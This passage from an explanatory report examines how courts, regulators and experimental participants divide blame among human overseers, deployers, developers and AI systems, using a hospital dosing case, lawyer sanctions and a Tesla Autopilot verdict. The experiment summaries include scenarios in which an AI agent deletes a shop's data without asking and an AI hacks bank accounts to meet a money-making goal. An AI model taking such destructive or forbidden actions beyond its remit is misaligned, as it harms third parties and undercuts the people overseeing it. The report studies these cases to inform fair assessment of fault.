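Rescaling keeps the 3 to 4 ratio between the overseer and the deployer, so the overseer gets about 43% (30 ÷ 70) and the deployer about 57% (40 ÷ 70). If the assessor instead gives the overseer 55%, the extra 12 points are blame moved from the machine to the overseer. This shift is unjustified, because taking the machine off the list adds no information about what the overseer did.

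Even 43% is 13 points more than the assessor first thought the overseer deserved. Rescaling, which American courts commonly use when a defendant can't pay, treats the machine as if it had never been involved. Giving the machine's whole share to the deployer treats the machine more like an employee, whose employer must answer for what they do. Neither rule is right in every case, so it is better to ask why the assessor gave the machine 30%.

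In the hospital case, the 30% might have been for using an old kidney result without saying so. The developer made those decisions, so the 30% belongs to the developer, whom the assessor had left off the list, and the overseer's share stays at 30%. Or it might have been for a label so convincing that almost anyone would have believed it. Part of that 30% would then be an excuse for the overseer, and rescaling would wrongly count the excuse against them.

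Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the fault they first give to an AI system. Each participant judged two of four scenarios, and in each scenario one company had developed and deployed the system. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

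Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check in both scenarios, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. In 71 (73%) of the 97 individual judgements that gave the system some blame, part of its share later went to the victim, the user or both, rather than to the company. Much of this was ordinary rescaling, but after allowing for that, extra blame still went to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

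Three participants illustrate the difference. Each first gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. When the AI system was removed as an option, one participant moved its whole 15% to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell even though its product could no longer be assigned any blame.

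The scenario closest to the work of today's AI agents involved lost data. A shop owner and a restaurant owner shared a web server, which the shop owner managed. He had ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner gave an AI system the password and asked it to fix his slow website, but did not mention that the server also held the shop's data. The system found the server full, assumed that order and delivery data more than a week old no longer mattered, and deleted them without asking. The shop owner lost $100,000.

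Participants gave the AI system some blame in 37% of judgements about this scenario. One participant gave it 65% of the blame because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately because the company was not directly involved. But the researchers had told participants that the company could easily have made the system ask first. Blaming the system let this participant overlook a design decision that people had made.

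The experiment has some weaknesses. No comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI system still on the list, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. The participants all had university degrees and answered alone, without the discussion that real jurors have. None of the users in the scenarios had the job of checking an AI system, and people may judge a professional more harshly.

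In a last round, some participants learned of a legal rule under which a single percentage point could decide the outcome, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who bears half the fault. Only 10 of their 258 judgements crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of such a rule. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave nearly the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% and justified this with an assumption that the scenario did not support. Someone who saw only the final explanations would have taken them for honest findings of fact.

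### Handovers from machine to human

An assessor who assigns no blame to the AI may still blame the person working with it too much. Avery calls this "fumble bias" in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. He asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to read 16 reports of accidents in which a self-driving car had told its driver to take over before the crash. For each report, they rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5. Every report averaged below 28, including those in which the driver had little recent practice or had taken over in a torrential rainstorm.

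Two more groups of 30 had to choose between the driver and the AI's developers, or between the driver and the company. Their averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so offering the developers or the company instead of the AI made little difference.

These figures don't prove that people were biased. The driver had control in every crash, and in some reports had been driving for half an hour or more. The scale also measured only relative fault, so participants couldn't say that the driver and the developer were both entirely to blame.

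Avery's second experiment is better evidence and closer to the hospital case. His 130 participants read about a judge who had to review every bail recommendation from an adviser but almost never departed from one. Half read that the adviser was an AI system, and half that it was a human expert. The adviser recommended $40,000 for a Black defendant, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later thought racial bias might explain the decision.

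On the same kind of scale, where 0 meant the judge was at fault and 50 meant equal fault, the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI system and 46.8 when it was a human expert. People blamed the judge and the human expert almost equally, but leaned towards blaming the judge over an AI system.

A single scale can't show whether the judge's blame went up or the adviser's went down, but Avery's explanation suggests the second. Participants gave the AI system 17.6 out of 100 for moral capacity and the human expert 50.5, and they tended to find less fault with those they thought had less moral capacity, though the relationship was weak. Blaming a machine less than a human expert is reasonable. It is unfair to the judge only if the judge gets the blame the machine can't bear and the people who built and chose the machine get none.

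In a final experiment with 80 people, Avery explained to half of them why people perform badly after a machine hands over to them. The average rose from 38.3 to 49.4, which eliminated the bias against the judge. But the explanation said outright that handovers set people up for failure, which came close to telling participants what to answer. Answers in this group also varied more, and Avery suggests that learning how badly people do after a handover may have made some participants blame the judge more.

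Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) studied cars in which a human and an automated system share the driving. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, people blamed the automated driver less when both had made mistakes. The pharmacist's case is similar, since the label was false and the pharmacist skipped the check. But a year later, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in the situations they tested.

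### When people blame the machine more

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also found that people can blame an AI system more than its human user. They told 50 British and American participants about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The AI system averaged 78 and the user 45. These add up to 123, so people don't treat blame as a fixed sum when they can rate each party separately.

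The result reversed when the user had ordered the hacking, with the user averaging 87 and the AI system 47. Participants seem to have cared most about who chose the harmful method, even when the other party carried it out.

The researchers next swapped the roles, so the AI system gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the AI system had only asked for money and the human chose to hack, the human's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that had made the same choice. When the AI system had explicitly ordered the hacking, blame for the human who obeyed still averaged about 87. People didn't accept "the AI told me to" as an excuse for an obvious crime. They might accept it more readily from a pharmacist who followed an AI system's plausible medical advice.

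Participants also assigned less blame to each party when there were more parties to blame, although nothing required them to. Adding a developer who had failed to run security tests lowered the user's blame. Describing the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, also lowered the user's average blame, from 50 to 28, though the user had done the same thing. The two figures come from separate groups of participants, so part of the gap may be chance. A hospital's investigation report could accidentally produce the same effect if it lists five software components and one pharmacist.

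Overseers' judgements of themselves follow a different pattern. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with six, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible. The two groups did differ in how responsible they held the AI system itself. An assessor shouldn't rely on how guilty an overseer feels, because participants with several options felt responsible for a crash that none of those options could have prevented.

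### Following or rejecting advice to depart from standard practice

Unlike these experiments, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether an AI system's advice makes a departure from normal practice look more reasonable. In the study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. The advice was to provide either standard or non-standard care. Participants thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, but saw no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting non-standard advice.

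In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American laypeople and extended it to 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. The advice concerned the chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

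| Advice and response | Dose given | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In the two rows with a non-standard dose, American laypeople and German physicians both thought the departure more reasonable when the AI system had recommended it. German laypeople rated it about the same either way.

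In the two rows with a standard dose, laypeople in both countries rated that dose slightly less reasonable when the physician had overruled the AI system to give it. German physicians' ratings leaned the same way, but the difference could have been due to chance. So a physician who follows normal practice may still be judged less favorably for overruling the AI system. The differences were under half a point on a seven-point scale, but they are consistent with Kirwan's worry that people will blame a professional for ignoring AI advice.

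Some professionals already share that worry. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding inside the skull, 21 of 65 radiologists were concerned about their legal position if they overrode the software. The survey doesn't show how a jury would treat them.

The results are weak grounds for excusing a pharmacist who skipped a required check. A physician may choose an unusual dose, but the hospital's procedure gave the pharmacist no discretion about the check. The label also didn't recommend skipping it, so the study more closely resembles version C, in which the system advised the pharmacist to release the order without the check. The participants judged only the physician, and couldn't say that the hospital or the developer was more at fault.

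The German physicians were more lenient overall than American laypeople, rating decisions about two-thirds of a point higher. They may have better understood how difficult the decision was, or they may have sympathised with a colleague. The results don't establish which explanation is right, so there is reason to include both peers and outsiders when judging an overseer.

### Why the results conflict

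| Experiment | The human's part | How participants answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery, cars | Took over before the crash | One scale from driver to AI | Driver blamed far more |
| Avery, bail | Approved wrong advice | One scale from judge to adviser | Judge blamed more if the adviser was an AI system |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Used the system, or suffered the harm | Shares adding up to 100% | Most never blamed the AI system |
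| Carro and Lagnado | Set a harmless goal | A separate scale for each party | AI system blamed more |
| Carro and Lagnado | Ordered the crime | A separate scale for each party | User blamed more |
| Tacconelli and colleagues | Accepted or rejected advice | Reasonableness of the physician only | AI support helped in two of three groups |

The most important difference is probably who made the harmful choice. The AI system decided to hack the bank accounts, while Avery's drivers had control of the car and his judge made the final decision on bail. People can blame the machine more in the first case and the human more in the other two without contradicting themselves.

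Avery's scale also automatically assigned to the human any fault that participants took away from the machine. Separate scales avoid this and let participants blame both parties heavily. Nguyen and colleagues trained participants to look for a failure of reasonable care before assigning any fault, which may have led more of them to give the machine none. Bank hacking is a deliberate crime, whereas most overseers who rely on a wrong output are at worst careless.

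Researchers disagree about what an experiment by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as showing relatively similar blame for a human, a group and a robot, while Carro and Lagnado cite it as showing less blame for the robot.

The bail experiment is the best guide to the pharmacist's case, because the judge also had to review a machine's output and usually accepted it. It suggests that people will blame the pharmacist somewhat more than someone who had trusted a colleague's wrong advice. The difference was about nine points out of 100 in a single experiment, so an assessor should look for the bias but not correct for it by a fixed amount.

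### Corrections for an assessor

1. Judge each party separately before writing down any percentages. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the same user much less when the AI system had two components instead of one.
2. If someone gives the AI system a share of the blame, ask which human decision that share refers to. In about a quarter of the relevant judgements in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, extra blame went to the user or the victim when the system could no longer bear any.
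3. Compare the overseer with someone who trusted a colleague's wrong advice. Avery's participants were harder on the judge when the adviser was a machine.
4. Before judging, find out how often overseers in the same conditions catch this kind of error. An explanation of handovers removed the tilt against the judge in Avery's last experiment, but measured detection rates would be less likely to push assessors towards one answer.
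5. List what the overseer could have done that would have prevented the harm, instead of relying on how responsible they feel. Faas and colleagues' participants felt responsible when they had several options, even if none would have worked.
6. Imagine that the overseer had done the opposite and the patient had suffered the same harm. If that would have looked just as bad, the assessor may be reacting to the injury or to the disagreement with the machine. Tacconelli and colleagues found that overruling the AI system cost physicians some credit with laypeople even when they gave the standard dose.
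7. Settle the shares, and write down the reasons, before anyone works out what each party will have to pay. A few of Nguyen and colleagues' participants moved a share across a legal threshold once they knew what it would cost.

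## How courts and professional regulators assign fault

A court must decide whether the pharmacist, the hospital and the developer were each legally at fault before it divides compensation among them. The patient would usually have to prove that a party failed to take reasonable care (negligence) and that this failure caused the injury.

### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. He decided that the barge's owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

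Suppose an hour of a pharmacist's time costs the hospital £40, so the three-minute check costs £2. The label is false for 1 order in 200. Suppose also that 1 false label in 20 leads to an injury, and that the average injury costs £20,000. The expected loss from releasing an order unchecked is then:

1/200 × 1/20 × £20,000 = £5

The check costs less than the expected loss, so the overseer should have made it. It would still be worth making if it caught only half of the harmful errors, because it would prevent an average loss of £2.50 per order. If the label were false only once in 500 orders, the expected loss would fall to £2 and the formula would no longer justify checking every order.

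This doesn't show whether the hospital or the pharmacist was at fault for the omission. The hospital could have bought the missing time for £2 an order by employing more pharmacists, but the pharmacist could not. At 90 seconds an order, spending three minutes checking one order would have delayed two others, so the pharmacist's burden was the risk to those two patients. If the expected cost of delay was more than £2.50 per patient, skipping the check was the better choice by Hand's reasoning. Delay would probably cost much less for a routine tablet and much more for an urgent antibiotic. On these figures, the hospital was clearly negligent, but the pharmacist may not have been.

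The case against the pharmacist is much stronger if this patient was obviously at risk. In the earlier example, the label was wrong for half of the patients whose kidneys had recently got worse. The expected loss for each of those patients is 1/2 × 1/20 × £20,000, or £500, which would justify delaying two routine orders.

The developer may have had the cheapest precaution. Suppose making the software use the newest kidney result would have cost £50,000, and the system handles a million orders a year. That is 5p an order in the first year, and the change could prevent most of the £5 loss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. But until the developer made that change, the hospital had a good reason to pay for the check.

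Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, also describes a case where the formula fails. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't, the doctors cannot verify its output, and the burden of checking is effectively infinite. He concludes that courts would struggle to say what a reasonable overseer or developer should have done, and might infer negligence from the accident itself. But an overseer would not be negligent for omitting an impossible check, and a court could still find the hospital negligent for relying on the system.

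His remedy is to give the organisations more specific duties. Deployers would have to train staff on simulated failures, and courts would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would help patients who can't inspect the system. But a developer could follow a general standard, keep excellent records and still supply a label that hides the date of the kidney result, so compliance should count as evidence of care but not as a complete defence.

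English judges weigh similar considerations without doing the calculation. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, lists these as the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity. The numbers are useful mainly because they expose assumptions, such as those about who could have provided the extra three minutes.

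### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Judges have dealt with many lawyers who relied on false AI output. A language model asked for legal research can invent a court decision with a plausible name, citation and quotations. The lawyer who signs a court filing is in the overseer's position, because perhaps nobody else on that side will check it before it reaches the judge. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 examples of AI errors in court documents from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States.

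*Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. One lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without checking it. Six of the cases it cited did not exist. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found bad faith because the lawyers had stood by the invented cases after the airline and the court questioned them, though he saw nothing inherently improper in using an AI tool.

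The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two sets of false citations. A junior barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the judges thought she had either used it or invented the cases deliberately. In the other matter, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. The judges also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps against such errors, and warned that courts would examine at future hearings whether they had.

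In later American decisions, the clearest factor that makes a sanction heavier is repetition after a warning. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in which a lawyer filed invented cases three times, including in his response to the court's order to explain the earlier ones. He had run his main brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Failla entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

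Lawyers who evade questions about their errors can also face large sanctions. After publishing *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, Mondaq reported that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had imposed a still larger, six-figure penalty. Mondaq notes that the lawyers had challenged the clerk's authority to demand an explanation, though they could have admitted the errors or withdrawn the citations. In Delaware, by contrast, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that the third had received the document at the last minute but still took responsibility for it.

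The fines don't follow a consistent scale. Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who never explained where the fake cases in her filing came from. Like the chief officer of the *Royal Majesty*, she described her usual routine, which included checking every citation by hand. The judge said that such a check would have exposed the fakes at once, yet he fined her only $2,500. Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) reports that two months later a New York appeals court fined another lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, although he had eventually admitted that AI was the likely source. Different judges, rules and client losses may explain some of the difference.

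Some courts have held others responsible besides the person who used the AI tool. In the Illinois case that Mondaq's first article describes, a partner used ChatGPT and did not verify the result. She knew that other partners would review the draft, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review, so each could assume that someone else was responsible for it. In December 2025 the court fined the partner $10,000 and the firm $50,000. Her claim that she had not known AI could invent cases was weak, because she had published on the dangers of unverified AI output and another court had already sanctioned her for the same thing.

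Courts can also make a reviewer who contributes little pay. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports a case in which the court ordered the local lawyer to pay 15% of the other side's costs, more than $14,000, for failing to take a meaningful part in the work despite a warning. The visiting lawyer who led the case had to pay the rest, more than $80,000. A California appeals court went further and held that lawyers must verify every authority personally and cannot delegate that duty. Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026) reports a $1,500 fine in that case.

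Whether a lawyer must have acted in bad faith depends on the rule the court uses. Judge Failla held that she had to find bad faith because she had raised the sanctions herself, and she found that the lawyer either knew his cases were worthless or had consciously avoided finding out. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied a rule on frivolous appeals to a lawyer named Amarsingh, whose brief contained seven invented citations. Amarsingh said she had not meant to misrepresent anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, her intentions were not decisive under that rule because the court judges the conduct objectively.

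The pharmacist has a better defence than most of these lawyers. A lawyer short of time can usually cite fewer cases, but the pharmacist could not release fewer orders without missing the hospital's target. The lawyers' citations also had no label marking them as verified. By 2026, lawyers' use of AI was well known to be risky. A Louisiana judge, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse" in reference to a lawyer who had asked the chatbot Claude to correct its own errors and then filed the result unread. The hospital, by contrast, had never told its pharmacists about old kidney results.

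### Clinicians who follow or reject AI advice

A lawyer can find out for certain whether a case exists, but a clinician often has to choose between an AI system's judgement and their own. In English law, the standard for medical negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a practice that experts support but can't defend.

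The pharmacist could point out that seven in ten colleagues skip the check. That probably satisfies the substitution test, but it may not satisfy *Bolam*, because colleagues who skip a check for lack of time don't necessarily think it proper to skip it. Even if they do think it proper, an expert still has to defend the practice as logical, which is hard when the check is a smaller burden than the loss it prevents. Berz says that a clinician who departs from an established protocol needs to explain why, or the court may infer negligence. The target would be a good explanation for skipping the check, and it would also help the patient prove that the hospital was negligent.

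The standard is objective, so a court does not normally lower it for a clinician with little experience. Judges therefore do not have to set a separate standard for each person, and patients can expect the same basic competence from everyone. The standard is harsher than the European definition of just culture, which refers to a person's own experience and training. A pharmacist whose employer trained them poorly on the label would still have to know what any competent pharmacist knows.

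Clinicians can be liable for following AI advice and for rejecting it. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, writes that most legal experts treat an assistive system as a tool and the clinician as responsible for the final decision. On this view, a doctor who carelessly accepts a wrong recommendation is in much the same position as one who misreads a test. But if AI tools become part of normal care, a doctor who ignores a correct recommendation may be negligent too. Iong worries that doctors will defer to the system against their own judgement because they expect a court to compare their decision with its recommendation.

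Berz argues that an AI system's better average performance should not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. She cites a study in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors on written cases, but also research in which widely used models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries in hospital settings. A doctor can't tell from a high average whether the system is right about an unusual patient. She thinks a duty to rely on AI arises only when the institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge both the tool and the particular output.

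This is a sensible answer to Kirwan's double bind. The law does not require clinicians to be right, so a clinician who reasonably follows or rejects the advice should not be liable. In practice, the clinician has to persuade a judge that the decision was reasonable, and a short note written at the time would help. Berz's conditions help the pharmacist somewhat, because the hospital had endorsed the label without explaining its limits. But the hospital required the check, so its endorsement did not permit the pharmacist to rely on the label alone.

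Missing records should not benefit whoever failed to keep them. The patient has to prove negligence, which is difficult if only the hospital or the developer knows how the system reached its output. Berz argues that a court may draw an adverse inference against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information under its control. If the hospital overwrote the record of the pharmacist's screen after the accident, it might struggle to convince a court that the date of the result was clearly visible.

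If the pharmacist is found negligent, the hospital usually pays. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, under a rule called *vicarious liability*, so the patient would sue the hospital. Iong describes proposals to add a duty that the hospital could not delegate to a machine, which would make the hospital liable even when no employee was careless. The patient with the unforeseeable neural-network dose could then claim against the hospital.

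A professional regulator instead decides whether the practitioner is fit to continue in practice. British health regulators consider whether fitness is impaired now, as well as what happened. Since *Cohen v General Medical Council* (2008), panels have had to consider whether the failing is easy to remedy, whether the practitioner has remedied it and how likely it is to recur. A pharmacist who was negligent once but understood the error might therefore keep an unrestricted licence. One who falsely recorded a recalculation would be in more trouble, because training on kidney function would not remedy dishonesty.

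### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In the American case *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury put most of the blame on the human driver but still made the developer pay damages. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

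McGee himself drove very badly. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) stressed that he was speeding in the dark and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. It also noted that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. McGee told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much," according to AP's *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question*.

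The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged that trust and failed to guard against it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Autopilot advertisement which claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs showed jurors video in which the system had identified the edge of the road, the stop sign's markings, the parked SUV and a pedestrian. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, watched drivers with a camera and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

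On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), $59 million for the dead woman's parents. Tesla owed 33% of that, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him a share of the responsibility.

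Tesla has not overturned the verdict so far. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom made public her refusal to set it aside, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court. The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and had misled the driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the award (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

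Tesla's best argument on liability is that its design should be judged by what was possible in 2019. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, points out that Florida courts must judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product. It adds that the missing features were not standard at the time, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The hospital's developer could not make this argument, because a safer design was easy and carried no such risk.

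The punitive damages may be more vulnerable. Tesla argues that Florida allows them only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that it caps them at three times the compensation the defendant itself owes. If the appeals court accepted only the argument about the cap, it would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million.

A defendant's share of fault also doesn't always limit what it has to pay. Tesla has to pay only its 33% of the compensation, but some American courts apply *joint and several liability*, under which an injured person can collect the whole amount from any one defendant at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying that rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims don't lose money when jurors shift blame from the machine to someone who can't pay. In the hospital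 case, with the earlier shares, the patient could then collect all $100,000 from the hospital, which would have to seek the developer's 35% itself.

### Statutes on oversight and liability

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system works, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

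Both articles place their duties on organisations, not the individual overseer. A hospital that gave a well-trained pharmacist 90 seconds for a check that takes three minutes would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 piece in The National Law Review, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would normally include medical devices.

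In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility for countering automation bias. The Act requires the developer to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The developer doesn't set the hospital's target or decide how many pharmacists are on duty. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that a duty to enable awareness will be easy to enforce, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly. They propose that technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. The experiments in which trained physicians still followed wrong advice support their doubts about awareness.

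The AI Act does not compensate injured patients, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive will help some of them because it treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts must presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. Htin describes this presumption but omits the requirement to show that the link is likely.

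Under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the injured person, so the pharmacist's skipped check would not reduce the patient's claim against the developer. The developer could try to recover part of the money from the hospital. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, which covers only products that reach the market after that date. It does not bind English courts. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI.

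Colorado is one of two American states that have dealt with the division of fault more directly. Its 2026 law, which replaced its earlier AI Act, requires courts to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the rule applies only to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law, and only when an automated system materially influenced an important decision, so a patient injured by a wrong dose could not use it.

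California's rule is broader. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else, including the human overseer, was at fault. In the hospital case, the developer could not argue that the software chose the old result by itself, but it could argue that the pharmacist should have opened the new one.

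The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that South Korea's law has placed safety and transparency duties on operators of high-impact AI since January 2026. Vietnam's law, in force since March, bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that control AI. The article suggests that letting staff lose their judgement through over-reliance on AI might break that law. That seems a stretch, but setting staff a target that makes the required check impossible looks closer to obstruction. Malaysia has proposed a right to have decisions reviewed by a human with the authority and competence to overrule the machine.

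### Where the law and just culture disagree

| Conduct | Likely legal response | Likely just-culture response |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake below the professional standard injures a patient | Damages for negligence, normally from the employer | Support, training or a change to the system |
| A common short cut under an impossible target injures a patient | Damages from the hospital; the pharmacist may also be negligent | No action against the individual alone |
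| A lawyer's first honest failure to check produces a false citation | Often a fine, even if nobody was misled | Probably coaching |
| A pharmacist recklessly ignores two warnings, but the dose happens to be safe | No negligence claim, because there is no injury | Discipline |

Much of the disagreement comes from the law's lower threshold. Under Regulation 376/2014, a pilot who reports an ordinary careless mistake is normally still protected, whereas a patient suing for negligence has to prove only ordinary carelessness. This is less unfair than it sounds, because damages are meant to repair a loss. A patient who needs dialysis after a pharmacist's mistake needs the money whether the pharmacist was reckless or distracted.

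Fines are harder to defend on the same basis. Amarsingh's sanction did not depend on bad faith, and a lawyer who says everyone was overworked gets little sympathy. Courts have reason to be strict, since judges and opponents waste time looking for cases that don't exist, and a false precedent could mislead a later court. But a just-culture manager would also ask whether the firm had given the lawyer time and a reliable way to check citations. *Ayinde* and the $50,000 fine in Illinois suggest that some judges have started to ask this too.

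Negligence law can also be too lenient. It gives the seven colleagues who skip the check no reason to change until a patient is hurt, and a reckless pharmacist owes nothing if the patient is unharmed. Marx's approach would treat the pharmacist the same whether or not the patient was harmed. A professional regulator can come closer to this than a civil court because it can act on dangerous or dishonest conduct before anyone is injured.

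Honest reports cause the most conflict in practice. The Delaware lawyer who took responsibility was not fined, but a patient's lawyer may be able to use a pharmacist's candid incident report to prove negligence. Keeping such reports out of court would encourage staff to write them, but the patient might have no other way to learn that nobody opened the kidney result. The conflict is smaller when the hospital pays the damages and does not punish the pharmacist for reporting, because the patient can then use the report without making other pharmacists afraid to write one.

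## Choosing the consequences

After the injury, the hospital should switch the label off and look for other patients whose dose was based on an old kidney result before it considers blame. The label is still appearing on orders, and by the earlier estimate, about 11 false labels a shift get no human check. The hospital can then decide what to do about the pharmacist without rushing.

### Matching responses to findings

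| Response to the overseer | Finding that would justify it | In the hospital case |
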